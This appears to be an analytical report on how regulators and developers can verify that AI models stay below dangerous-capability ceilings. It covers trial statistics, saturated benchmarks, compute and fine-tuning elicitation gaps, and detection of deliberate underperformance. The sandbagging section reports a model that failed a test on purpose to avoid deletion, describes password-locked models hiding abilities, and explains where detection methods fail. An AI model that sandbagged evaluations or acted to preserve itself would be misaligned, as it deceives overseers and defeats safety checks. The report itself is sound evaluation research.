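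| Trials, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 205 | 1.5% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1% |

Putting the bound into the formula for repeated attempts gives 1 − 0.05^(k/n), so only the ratio of attempts to trials matters. A user who tries as often as the tester did could have up to a 95% chance of success. To lower that bound to 1%, the tester needs about 300 trials for every attempt the user will make. At the $2,000 of computing per trial in the earlier sample rule for exploits, 50 trials would cost $100,000, and the 6,000 needed to cover 20 attempts by one user would cost $12 million. To ensure that nobody succeeds, k must include everyone's attempts, and no affordable number of trials is enough.

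Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which one worked. An exploit is easy to test by running it. Testing a set of instructions for growing a pathogen could take weeks of laboratory work, so an attacker who received 50 different answers, only one of them correct, couldn't easily find the correct one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Opus 5 model reports that Claude Sonnet 5 built no complete exploits on ExploitBench, the benchmark of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Claude Sonnet 5 had five trials on each of 41 flaws and failed all 205, so the upper bound on its success rate is 1.5%.

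This bound assumes that the trials were independent, and they probably weren't. If Sonnet 5 lacks a technique that a flaw requires, it will tend to fail all five trials on that flaw. In the extreme case, where all five results for each flaw are the same, the test amounts to 41 independent trials, and the bound rises to 7%. A fault in the scaffold could be worse still, because it could make every trial fail.

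The bound also assumes that the tasks represent what attackers will attempt. Forty-one flaws in one JavaScript engine may be a poor guide to flaws in Windows or in a hospital's network. Even within the same engine, the test measures average success over a fixed list, while an attacker can look for the easiest target.

A count of complete exploits also gives little warning of what later models will be able to do. Opus 4.8 built only two, but it demonstrated 40% of the intermediate abilities that ExploitBench checks. Its successor, Opus 5, demonstrated 70% and built 99 exploits, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained it on cybersecurity tasks. Sonnet 5 had already demonstrated 31%, not far below Opus 4.8. This is why Clymer and colleagues want developers to measure easier versions of a dangerous task as well as the task itself.

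### When models reach the top of a test

A test is saturated when the best models score at or near the maximum, so it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. A test used to verify a capability ceiling can stop being useful before then. Failing a proxy task is evidence that a model lacks the capability the task stands in for, but once models pass, the task no longer provides that evidence, even if they could still score higher.

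Anthropic used to report a set of "rule-out" tasks for AI research, reasoning that a model that failed them lacked skills it would probably need to speed up research meaningfully. By July, Opus 5 had exceeded the top human performance thresholds on all but two of them. On one task, it made a piece of low-level code run 449 times faster, where Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human effort. Yet staff who had used Opus 5 in their daily work did not find it close to replacing the company's researchers, particularly the senior ones. A model could score high whether or not it could replace researchers, and Anthropic stopped relying on the scores. It also dropped CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, because the best models were scoring at or near the maximum.

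Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model released with two levels of safeguards) reports that the company did not run the old research tasks at all. Anthropic also planned to retire, for a different reason, a test of whether models can design DNA that escapes the checks of companies that synthesise it. Mythos 5.1 met all the grading criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but the automatic grader might reject valid designs and accept others that would not produce a working virus. Anthropic therefore doubted that the scores were a good guide to real designs. A low score on a test like this is poor evidence of inability, however many trials are run.

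The same card describes a test of how well a model can run an online influence campaign. The version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people.

Developers can write harder tests, but they need something to rely on in the meantime. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how, in February 2026, with most of the autonomy tests saturated, Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 4.6 primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. These people know the work well, but they work for the company whose model they were assessing, and nobody can rerun their judgement the way they could rerun a benchmark.

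Anthropic has since built a new test, CoBench, that current models do fail. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. It also scored slightly below Opus 5, although employees thought Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One explanation Anthropic offers is that Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations. If so, CoBench partly measures how long a model keeps looking, which a developer or user could change with a different prompt.

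### Models that nobody can clear

CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, is the clearest case of a test that leaves the answer open. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for experts. None of this measures whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and treated Mythos 5.1 as though it did, as it had with earlier and weaker models. (In the summary at the front of the same document, it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model does have CB-1 capabilities.)

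Under a capability threshold, a developer loses fairly little by taking this precaution, because it can still release the model with safeguards, although these block some legitimate requests. OpenAI took a similar approach with its model Astra in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for software attacks, the highest in its framework. Without waiting for a firm finding, it tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

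A ceiling can't be applied this way, because the only precaution available is to forbid the model. A rule against every model that might have CB-1 capabilities would have taken Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its more capable successors away from everyone who uses them for programming and translation, even though nobody had found that any of these models could help a novice make a weapon. A rule against only the models that testers have shown to be over the limit would reward developers for running inconclusive tests.

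The choice between these rules matters at least as much as the number in the limit. Clymer and colleagues recommend tolerating lower probabilities of harm for more severe outcomes, which would mean using the strict rule for weapons that could kill thousands and the lenient one for minor crime. The strict rule also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests. That incentive could work well for exploits, since a tester can have the model attempt the real task. Better tests for biological weapons would still have to use proxy tasks, so a developer could spend heavily and still be unable to show that a harmless model is below the limit.

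### What happened to inability arguments

Clymer and colleagues predicted in 2024 that inability arguments, which hold that an AI system is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, would stop working as systems became more capable. They rated these arguments as potentially strong evidence but "weak" on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those abilities. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards worked or that the model was trustworthy.

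For software attacks, this happened within about two years. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes models that completed apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and, in 2025, began completing tasks that usually require ten or more years of experience. A non-expert with such a model may not need to gain an apprentice's skills, so the scenario that Goemans and colleagues chose as an easy case for ruling out risk is now hard to rule out for any leading model.

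In mid-2026, OpenAI could still argue that its models were below the Critical level. That level requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI could no longer argue this after testing Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. Since the benchmark's flaws were public and Astra might have seen solutions in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. In that test, the model found and used two unreported flaws. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser, and it built a chain of exploits that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold but that its safeguards were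 good enough for release. A ceiling at the same level would have forbidden the release.

Anthropic also now relies on its safeguards, rather than on inability arguments, for known biological weapons. It still makes inability arguments for novel weapons, but they are much less measurable. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace a leading weapons specialist because experts who worked with the model found weaknesses in it. The model rarely had new ideas, reassured users about obstacles that were real, and sometimes misreported a paper's findings. The biologists' median rating of its uplift was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

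Other evidence from the same card points the other way. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell them from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Planning a defence is not the same as making a weapon, and five teams is a very small sample. Still, the threshold concerns whether a team with the model could do without a specialist, and in this exercise the generalists very nearly could. The experts had also mostly used an earlier version of the model, trained not to refuse. Anthropic suspected that this version's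 weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's, and said that this modestly reduced its confidence.

Anthropic used no human testers for Opus 5 because it judged that the model's capabilities did not exceed those of Mythos 5. Opus 5 had matched or slightly beaten Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, but the evidence that it was weaker included an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in the other. It got stuck checking its own results both times, which is informative about how it works. But the two failures are very weak statistical evidence, since failing two out of two trials is compatible with a success rate of up to 78%.

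The other main claim that still stands is that models can't replace AI researchers. It is based on CoBench and the experience of the researchers who might be replaced. The claim covers only one of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research. The other is a sustained doubling in the rate of progress because of AI. Anthropic reported in September that its internal measures did not show such a doubling, but it redacted many of those measures from its public risk report.

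Sonnet 5's 205 failures on ExploitBench are better evidence than any of this, but Sonnet 5 is well behind the leading models. When testers can still use a repeatable test of the real task to check an argument that a model can't do something, the model is usually a weaker one like this.

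## How much ability a test leaves hidden

Sonnet 5 failed all 205 of its ExploitBench trials, but Anthropic chose the tools and budget for those trials. Somebody with better tools or more money might get exploits out of the same model. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test measured and the ability a determined user could obtain. The gap can be large even when neither the model nor its developer is trying to hide anything.

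According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about what a model can do applies only to the tested configuration unless it also describes how the testers elicited the ability. Many published results leave this out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 sources for benchmark scores and found that 42 did not state a token limit.

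### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Some of the gap comes from plain mistakes in the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a benchmark whose prompt called for the model to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. A model can't follow both instructions, so its low score is partly the tester's fault. Tools cause more trouble than prompts, and in many tests of agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, tool-use errors account for more than half of the failed tasks. The score alone doesn't distinguish a model that didn't understand a software flaw from one that never got its debugger to start, but a tester can tell them apart by reading the transcripts.

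A test without mistakes can still miss some of a model's ability if its scaffold is weak. In the ExploitBench comparison, for example, one model built complete exploits only inside a proprietary scaffold.

### Inference compute

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task. A model with a small token budget may run out before it finishes. McFadyen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much the budget matters. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added AISI's existing results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models. Token budgets were roughly ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. When a model's working memory filled up, the scaffold replaced the earlier part of the run with the model's own summary of it.

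Each model could also submit up to 999 answers in a run. After each answer, the scaffold showed whether the answer was correct in one condition, and only confirmed that it had been saved in the other. Each model made five runs per task in each condition. The table gives the average gain in percentage points when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the study's maximum.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Maximum in the study | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback | Still improving at the maximum |
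|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 | All six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | Some models |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 | Mostly newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 | One or two models |
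| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | None |

The two software benchmarks look insensitive to compute partly because their usual budgets are already large, and the study less than doubled them. The gain is bigger from a smaller starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on both benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is a real exception, since a budget more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

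The cybersecurity results matter most for a ceiling on software attacks, and most of those curves had not levelled off. On 71 exercises in breaking into practice systems, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5 had got stuck early and Mythos Preview had completed most of the attack.

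AISI has a plausible explanation for why more tokens keep helping. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed to finish a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which tend to be the ones a ceiling is meant to cover. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

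Small budgets also hide more of what newer models can do. Newer models in the study solved harder tasks, and on most benchmarks they solved them more consistently, but they did not always use fewer tokens. AISI had been tracking the length of cyber task that the best models can complete 80% of the time. For models released over the past year, that length grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator that kept the same small budget year after year would see a growing ability as a slowly growing one. (There are exceptions. On 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, newer models did worse than their predecessors.)

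### Repeated attempts

Models scored higher on all five main benchmarks when they could give further answers in the same run. The gain over the first answer ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not.

McFadyen and colleagues measured these gains by counting a run as successful if any answer in it was correct, even when the model had no feedback. When they counted only the first or the last answer, most scores fell. HealthBench scores fell most because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Counting any correct answer gives about the right score for exploits, which are easy to check, but too high a score for laboratory instructions.

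A tester who makes too few attempts can also miss a rare success. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs. If its true success rate was 10%, a tester who stopped after three runs would have had a 73% chance of seeing no success.

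### One model on both sides of a ceiling

Suppose a ceiling forbids models from succeeding at more than 20% of a fixed set of attack tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. It also found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. With a budget of T tokens, the model's success rate in percent is then roughly

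s(T) = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(T ÷ 2 million)

This model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and about 18% at 10 million, so it passes both tests. It reaches the ceiling at about 14 million and is well over it at 50 million. A regulator would not save much per run by testing at 10 million tokens instead of 50 million. In AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testers spend more because they repeat runs over many tasks, which an attacker with one target doesn't have to do.

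The attacker could also spend the 50 million tokens on 25 short runs of 2 million each. If every run had an independent 5% chance on every task, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, far more often than the single long run. But a 5% average could mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case 25 short runs are no better than one. Results on long tasks look more like the second case. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten runs, scores rose by only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, but by 19 on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench. For some of the newest models, splitting the budget lowered the FrontierMath score. A test for a ceiling on long attacks therefore needs long runs and can't substitute short ones.

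AISI found that the length of cyber task one recent model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. The model would have been under a two-hour ceiling on the first measurement and over it on the second.

### Training a model towards the worst case

Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it for the forbidden task. (Whether training can restore an ability that a developer deliberately removed is a separate question.) Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025, OpenAI made an early attempt to measure how much such fine-tuning could increase a model's abilities. The company's tests had found the default model below its "High" level for both biology and software attacks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked whether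 an attacker could raise it to that level. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, then to score as high as possible in each field. Its biology scores rose a good deal. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the experts' baseline. Part of the improvement came from removing the refusals and part from better use of a web browser. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3, a hosted model that the company had judged to be below "High", by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three.

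Training for software attacks raised the model's scores on professional-level exercises by less than the margin of error, and the trained model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the exercises. Most failures occurred because the model misjudged how long its tools would take or gave up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge.

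OpenAI treated these results as a worst-case estimate, and they contributed to its decision to release the model. But they are an upper bound only for attackers no better equipped than the team that ran the study. Wallace and colleagues list some ways they may have fallen short, including small training sets, basic scaffolds and no further pretraining. A better scaffold might well fix bad time management, so the weak result on software attacks was probably the less likely of the two to hold.

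METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published its criteria for "High". The company said it had recorded thresholds for biology internally in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders could therefore see how much the training had raised the scores, but not what increase would have stopped the release.

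Open-weight models have since become much stronger, and published tests of them have not always included this kind of training. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 reports none, although Moonshot AI was about to publish the weights. The best evidence on how much further training can add comes from GLM-5.3, a commercial model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026. It uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, released in June. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company credited all the gains to additional training of that base model.

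Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to a report in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model can build complete exploits on its own. The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

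Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change from further training because gpt-oss had already had so much. That was reasonable for gpt-oss, but GLM-5.2 was also a finished model. For a ceiling, it makes no difference whether Z.ai taught the model something new or revealed an ability it already had, if a user could do the same training. That depends on whether anybody outside a company like Z.ai could afford it.

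### Which attacker to plan for

A ceiling based on everything the best-equipped laboratory could get out of a model might forbid a useful model because of an ability that no real attacker would obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, let alone to retrain it for months. Tests can also be unrealistically easy. Wallace and colleagues think that hundreds of attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code, but would probably deter one who has to stay undetected on a live system. The Last Ones, for example, has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

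This objection is much stronger against some sources of the gap than others. It hardly applies to inference compute at $10 a run, or to a scaffold that anyone can download. It is strong against fine-tuning that costs a million dollars and needs a specialist team, provided that the developer keeps the weights. Once the weights are public, only one team has to do the training and publish the result for novices to use it without the money or skill to train it themselves. METR points out that OpenAI's study excluded the case of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes it.

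The tester should choose how to elicit the ability based on the actor named in the limit. If the limit concerns a novice criminal using a hosted model, a good public scaffold and a few hundred dollars of tokens per task are probably enough. For an open-weight model, the tester should also test the most capable retrained version that anyone is likely to share, even if the limit concerns only novices.

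### Safety margins and how they age

To allow for scaffolds that testers miss or that appear later, a regulator can set the test limit below the real one:

test limit = real limit − safety margin

The margin should cover the ability users are likely to gain while the approval lasts. US officials face a similar decision about software attacks. According to CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to maintain a classified benchmarking process and use it to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If they choose a benchmark score, they will also have to decide how much ability that score might miss.

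The part of the margin due to inference compute is the easiest to estimate, because a tester can run the model at several compute budgets and extrapolate from the scores. AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones. Extrapolation fails when every low-compute run scores zero. A regulator that ran The Last Ones at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens and recorded only complete attacks would have had three zeros and no trend to extrapolate. Recording how many of the 32 steps the model completed gives a usable curve.

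For scaffolds and fine-tuning, a regulator could estimate the coming year's gains by retesting models that passed a year ago, using today's best public scaffolds and fine-tuned versions, and measuring how much the scores rise. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated such gains as the extra training compute that would have improved a model by the same amount. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Those figures describe an earlier generation of models. A margin based on old models is likely to be too small if newer ones make better use of extra compute and tools, as they did in AISI's results.

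For the imaginary model with the 20% ceiling, a margin can quickly use up the whole limit. Suppose the price of tokens halves every year, so an attacker with a fixed budget can buy twice as many each year. Each doubling adds 5.4 points on that curve. An approval that lasts three years then needs a margin of about 16 points for falling prices alone, which leaves a test limit of about 4%. If better scaffolds add another 5 points over those three years, the test limit falls below zero and no model can pass. With a one-year approval and the same rates of improvement, the margin is about 7 points and the test limit is 13%.

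Approvals that expire quickly work only for hosted models, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. If a regulator had approved GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with a margin to cover a year of improvements in scaffolds, Z.ai's further training would have tested that margin within two months.

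## Models that score low on purpose

The 1.5% bound on Sonnet 5's success rate assumes that the model attempted the exploit in all 205 trials. A model that deliberately failed all 205 trials might succeed most of the time for another user. Neither more trials of the same kind nor a bigger budget would reveal this.

### What causes it

Van der Weij and colleagues define sandbagging as strategic underperformance during an evaluation. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure, where the model lacks the ability, and from refusal on safety grounds.

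Models sometimes score low on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out every correct answer on a test and then deliberately failed it to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

The developer can also be the cause. Under a ceiling, a company could train its model to fail the regulator's exploit test and still sell the full ability to customers who knew how to unlock it. (Quietly limiting the help that ordinary users get is a different practice.)

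Training can also hide an ability by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) gives the example of unlearning, which is training meant to remove a skill from a finished model. If the unlearning is shallow, the model may stop showing the skill but keep it. Similarly, a model trained not to refuse may learn to give poor answers instead if the training addresses only open refusals. Such accidents aren't strategic, but the tester sees the same low score. A ceiling would probably make them more common, because developers would have to suppress abilities to sell their models.

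The cause of a deliberately low score affects who is to blame and how a tester might detect it. A model that decides on its own to fail a test may reason about the decision in writing, where a monitor could read it, but a model trained to fail doesn't need to reason about it at all.

### Building models with a known hidden ability

Researchers test detection methods on models whose hidden ability they can measure, because nobody knows which ordinary models are sandbagging. The quick way to create such a model is to tell it in the prompt to underperform, which leaves its weights unchanged. The other way, called password-locking, is to train it to underperform unless the prompt contains a particular trigger. The researchers keep the trigger from the testers and measure the hidden ability as the difference between the model's scores with and without it.

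Models prompted to underperform are easier to expose than models trained to do it. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to models' weights, which can disrupt the underperformance more than the underlying skill. The noise typically about doubled the scores of prompted models. It raised the scores of trained models by an average of 9% on tasks where they were deliberately underperforming and 4% on tasks where they weren't, a difference too small to rely on.

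Niyigaba and colleagues recorded the activity of attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text, in four open-weight models. They did this while each model answered questions honestly and again while it had an incentive to answer wrongly. They then sorted the heads into groups that tend to be active together. Connections within the groups weakened under sandbagging in all 16 combinations of model and sorting method. Switching off the heads that changed most recovered more of the suppressed ability than switching off randomly chosen heads, and it lowered scores by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models answered honestly.

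The result is promising, but choosing the heads required comparing honest and dishonest runs of the same model. A tester given an unfamiliar model has no run known to be honest.

### The auditing game

The most informative test of detection methods so far is a contest whose results the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic published in December 2025. A red team of three or four people built five models, some of which hid an ability. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks covered reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, tic-tac-toe and capture-the-flag hacking exercises. The blue team received the models' weights and test results and, for comparison, a weaker model it knew to be harmless.

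A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when it received its password. A benign model could not score more than 5 points below the model the red team built it from. Taylor and colleagues say they needed the second rule because nobody has a reliable way to verify that a model has actually lost an ability. Verifying compliance with a strict ceiling often means verifying such a loss.

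Two of the five models were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on the capture-the-flag exercises. The other three were benign, but the red team had made them confusing. Maple occasionally switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning, and Yew was an ordinary small model padded to look bigger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' outputs, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct demonstrations of a task. The team did not learn its first-phase results before the second phase began. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to every benign model, with understandable evidence for each accusation.

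| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on capture-the-flag only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model out of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin flips would have averaged two and a half. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". Training then revealed that Cedar was scoring low on purpose and Maple was not, but it also led the team to drop its correct suspicion of Oak.

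Even the first verdict on Oak was partly luck. The team put the probability at 75% for the capture-the-flag exercises, where Oak really was sandbagging, and at 92% for the reasoning tasks, where it wasn't. (Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because of the rules for winning.)

### Outputs, probes and a single demonstration

Reading the outputs had worked fairly well in a 40-hour practice round with simpler models. The team caught one of the two sandbaggers that way and accused no benign models. In the real game, the team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's outputs and plenty in those of the benign models. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy as suspiciously close to half, and some impossible arithmetic as a sign of deliberate failure. Yew looked suspicious because it repeated commands that had already failed, as weak models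 do.

Changing the prompts worked no better. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for surprising jumps in the scores. Many of these prompts raised benign models' scores at least as much as the sandbaggers', and different benign models improved with different prompts. The team found no principled way to tell which jumps indicated sandbagging.

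Probes, which are simple statistical detectors that read a model's internal activity, gave better information. The team trained them on the difference between a model's activity when pretending to be honest and when pretending to be dishonest. Cedar's readings for deception were high on many tasks, more consistently than any other model's, and relying on them would have somewhat improved the first-phase verdicts. However, harmless verbal habits also set off the probes on Baobab, and the team couldn't find a clean way to correct for this. On Oak, the probes failed the team's own check because the readings did not rise when the team told Oak to underperform. The team was right to ignore Oak's readings, but it trusted the good readings from Cedar too little.

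The most effective method was to train the model on one correct demonstration. The team took a single transcript of a stronger model solving a question from the test, trained the suspect model on it many times, and kept the version with the best score. Cedar then scored higher than it did with its password. The team ran out of time to set up the same training for capture-the-flag exercises, so it did not try the method on Oak during the game. When the researchers tried it afterward, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

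Training on a demonstration revealed the hidden ability only when the demonstration came from the right task. Training Cedar on a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points, because Cedar was underperforming broadly. Training Oak on reasoning or programming did not raise its capture-the-flag score, which is why the blue team cleared it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't bring out the hidden ability in either of them. Wallace and colleagues began with a similar step when they tested gpt-oss for OpenAI, but that step alone would not have exposed a model like Cedar.

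### Why removal is easier than detection

A jump in score after demonstrations doesn't prove that a model was hiding ability, because the demonstrations also improved some benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and so did the trusted comparison model on a set of reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and models could copy one winning game move for move.

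A detector has to catch sandbagging models without flagging benign ones. Suppose that one model in twenty is sandbagging, and that a detector flags 80% of the sandbagging models and 30% of the benign ones. Only about 12% of the flagged models would then be sandbagging. Removing sandbagging through training is less demanding, because it only has to ensure that no model performs below its real ability. The training still works if it also improves a benign model.

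Removing deliberate underperformance is usually enough to apply a capability ceiling. The ceiling limits what a model can do, so a regulator can train every model on demonstrations of the forbidden task and apply the limit to the new scores, without deciding whether anybody meant to deceive.

Scores after training can be too high, though. With its password, Oak gained only 13 points on the capture-the-flag exercises, so most of the 35 points it gained from training did not come from the ability the red team had hidden. Keeping the best of many trained versions also raises the score slightly. The excess hardly matters for an open-weight model, because any user could do the same training. But a hosted model could fail the test because of an ability that none of its customers could obtain.

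The game also supports a premise of the inability argument, that fine-tuning reliably brings out an ability if the model has it. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models across both rounds and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates. They also note that both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same Llama model, and that some methods looked useful only after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

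A more basic limit is that the red team trained the underperformance in directly. That imitates a dishonest developer reasonably well, but a model that sandbags for its own reasons may be different. It might be easier to catch, since it may have to reason about when and how to fail. It might also resist the training. It could perform well whenever it recognised that it was in training and fail elsewhere. Or it could never succeed during training, which would leave methods that reward successful attempts with nothing to reward.

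All the tasks in the game also had clear correct answers. For open-ended research, there may be no correct demonstration to train on.

### Scores below chance

A tester who can only ask a model questions has one other way to find hidden knowledge, which is to check whether the model scores well below chance on a multiple-choice test. Neuropsychologists use this method with people who may be exaggerating an impairment. Someone who knows nothing will still get some answers right by guessing, so a person who scores well below that level probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

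On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average. The probability of getting 10 or fewer is

P(X ≤ 10) = Σₖ₌₀¹⁰ C(100, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00014

or about 1 in 7,000. A model that scores 10 has therefore almost certainly not been guessing at random, and avoiding the right answers is a likely explanation.

The test misses a lot of faking. Scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking, and a model that deliberately answered 25 questions correctly would look like it was guessing. The test also doesn't apply to tasks like building exploits, where guessing has practically no chance of success, so no score can be below chance.

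In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the test on three small models that had been told to underperform deliberately. Each model was given 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Guessing would have given a score of 10%. No model scored significantly below that in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

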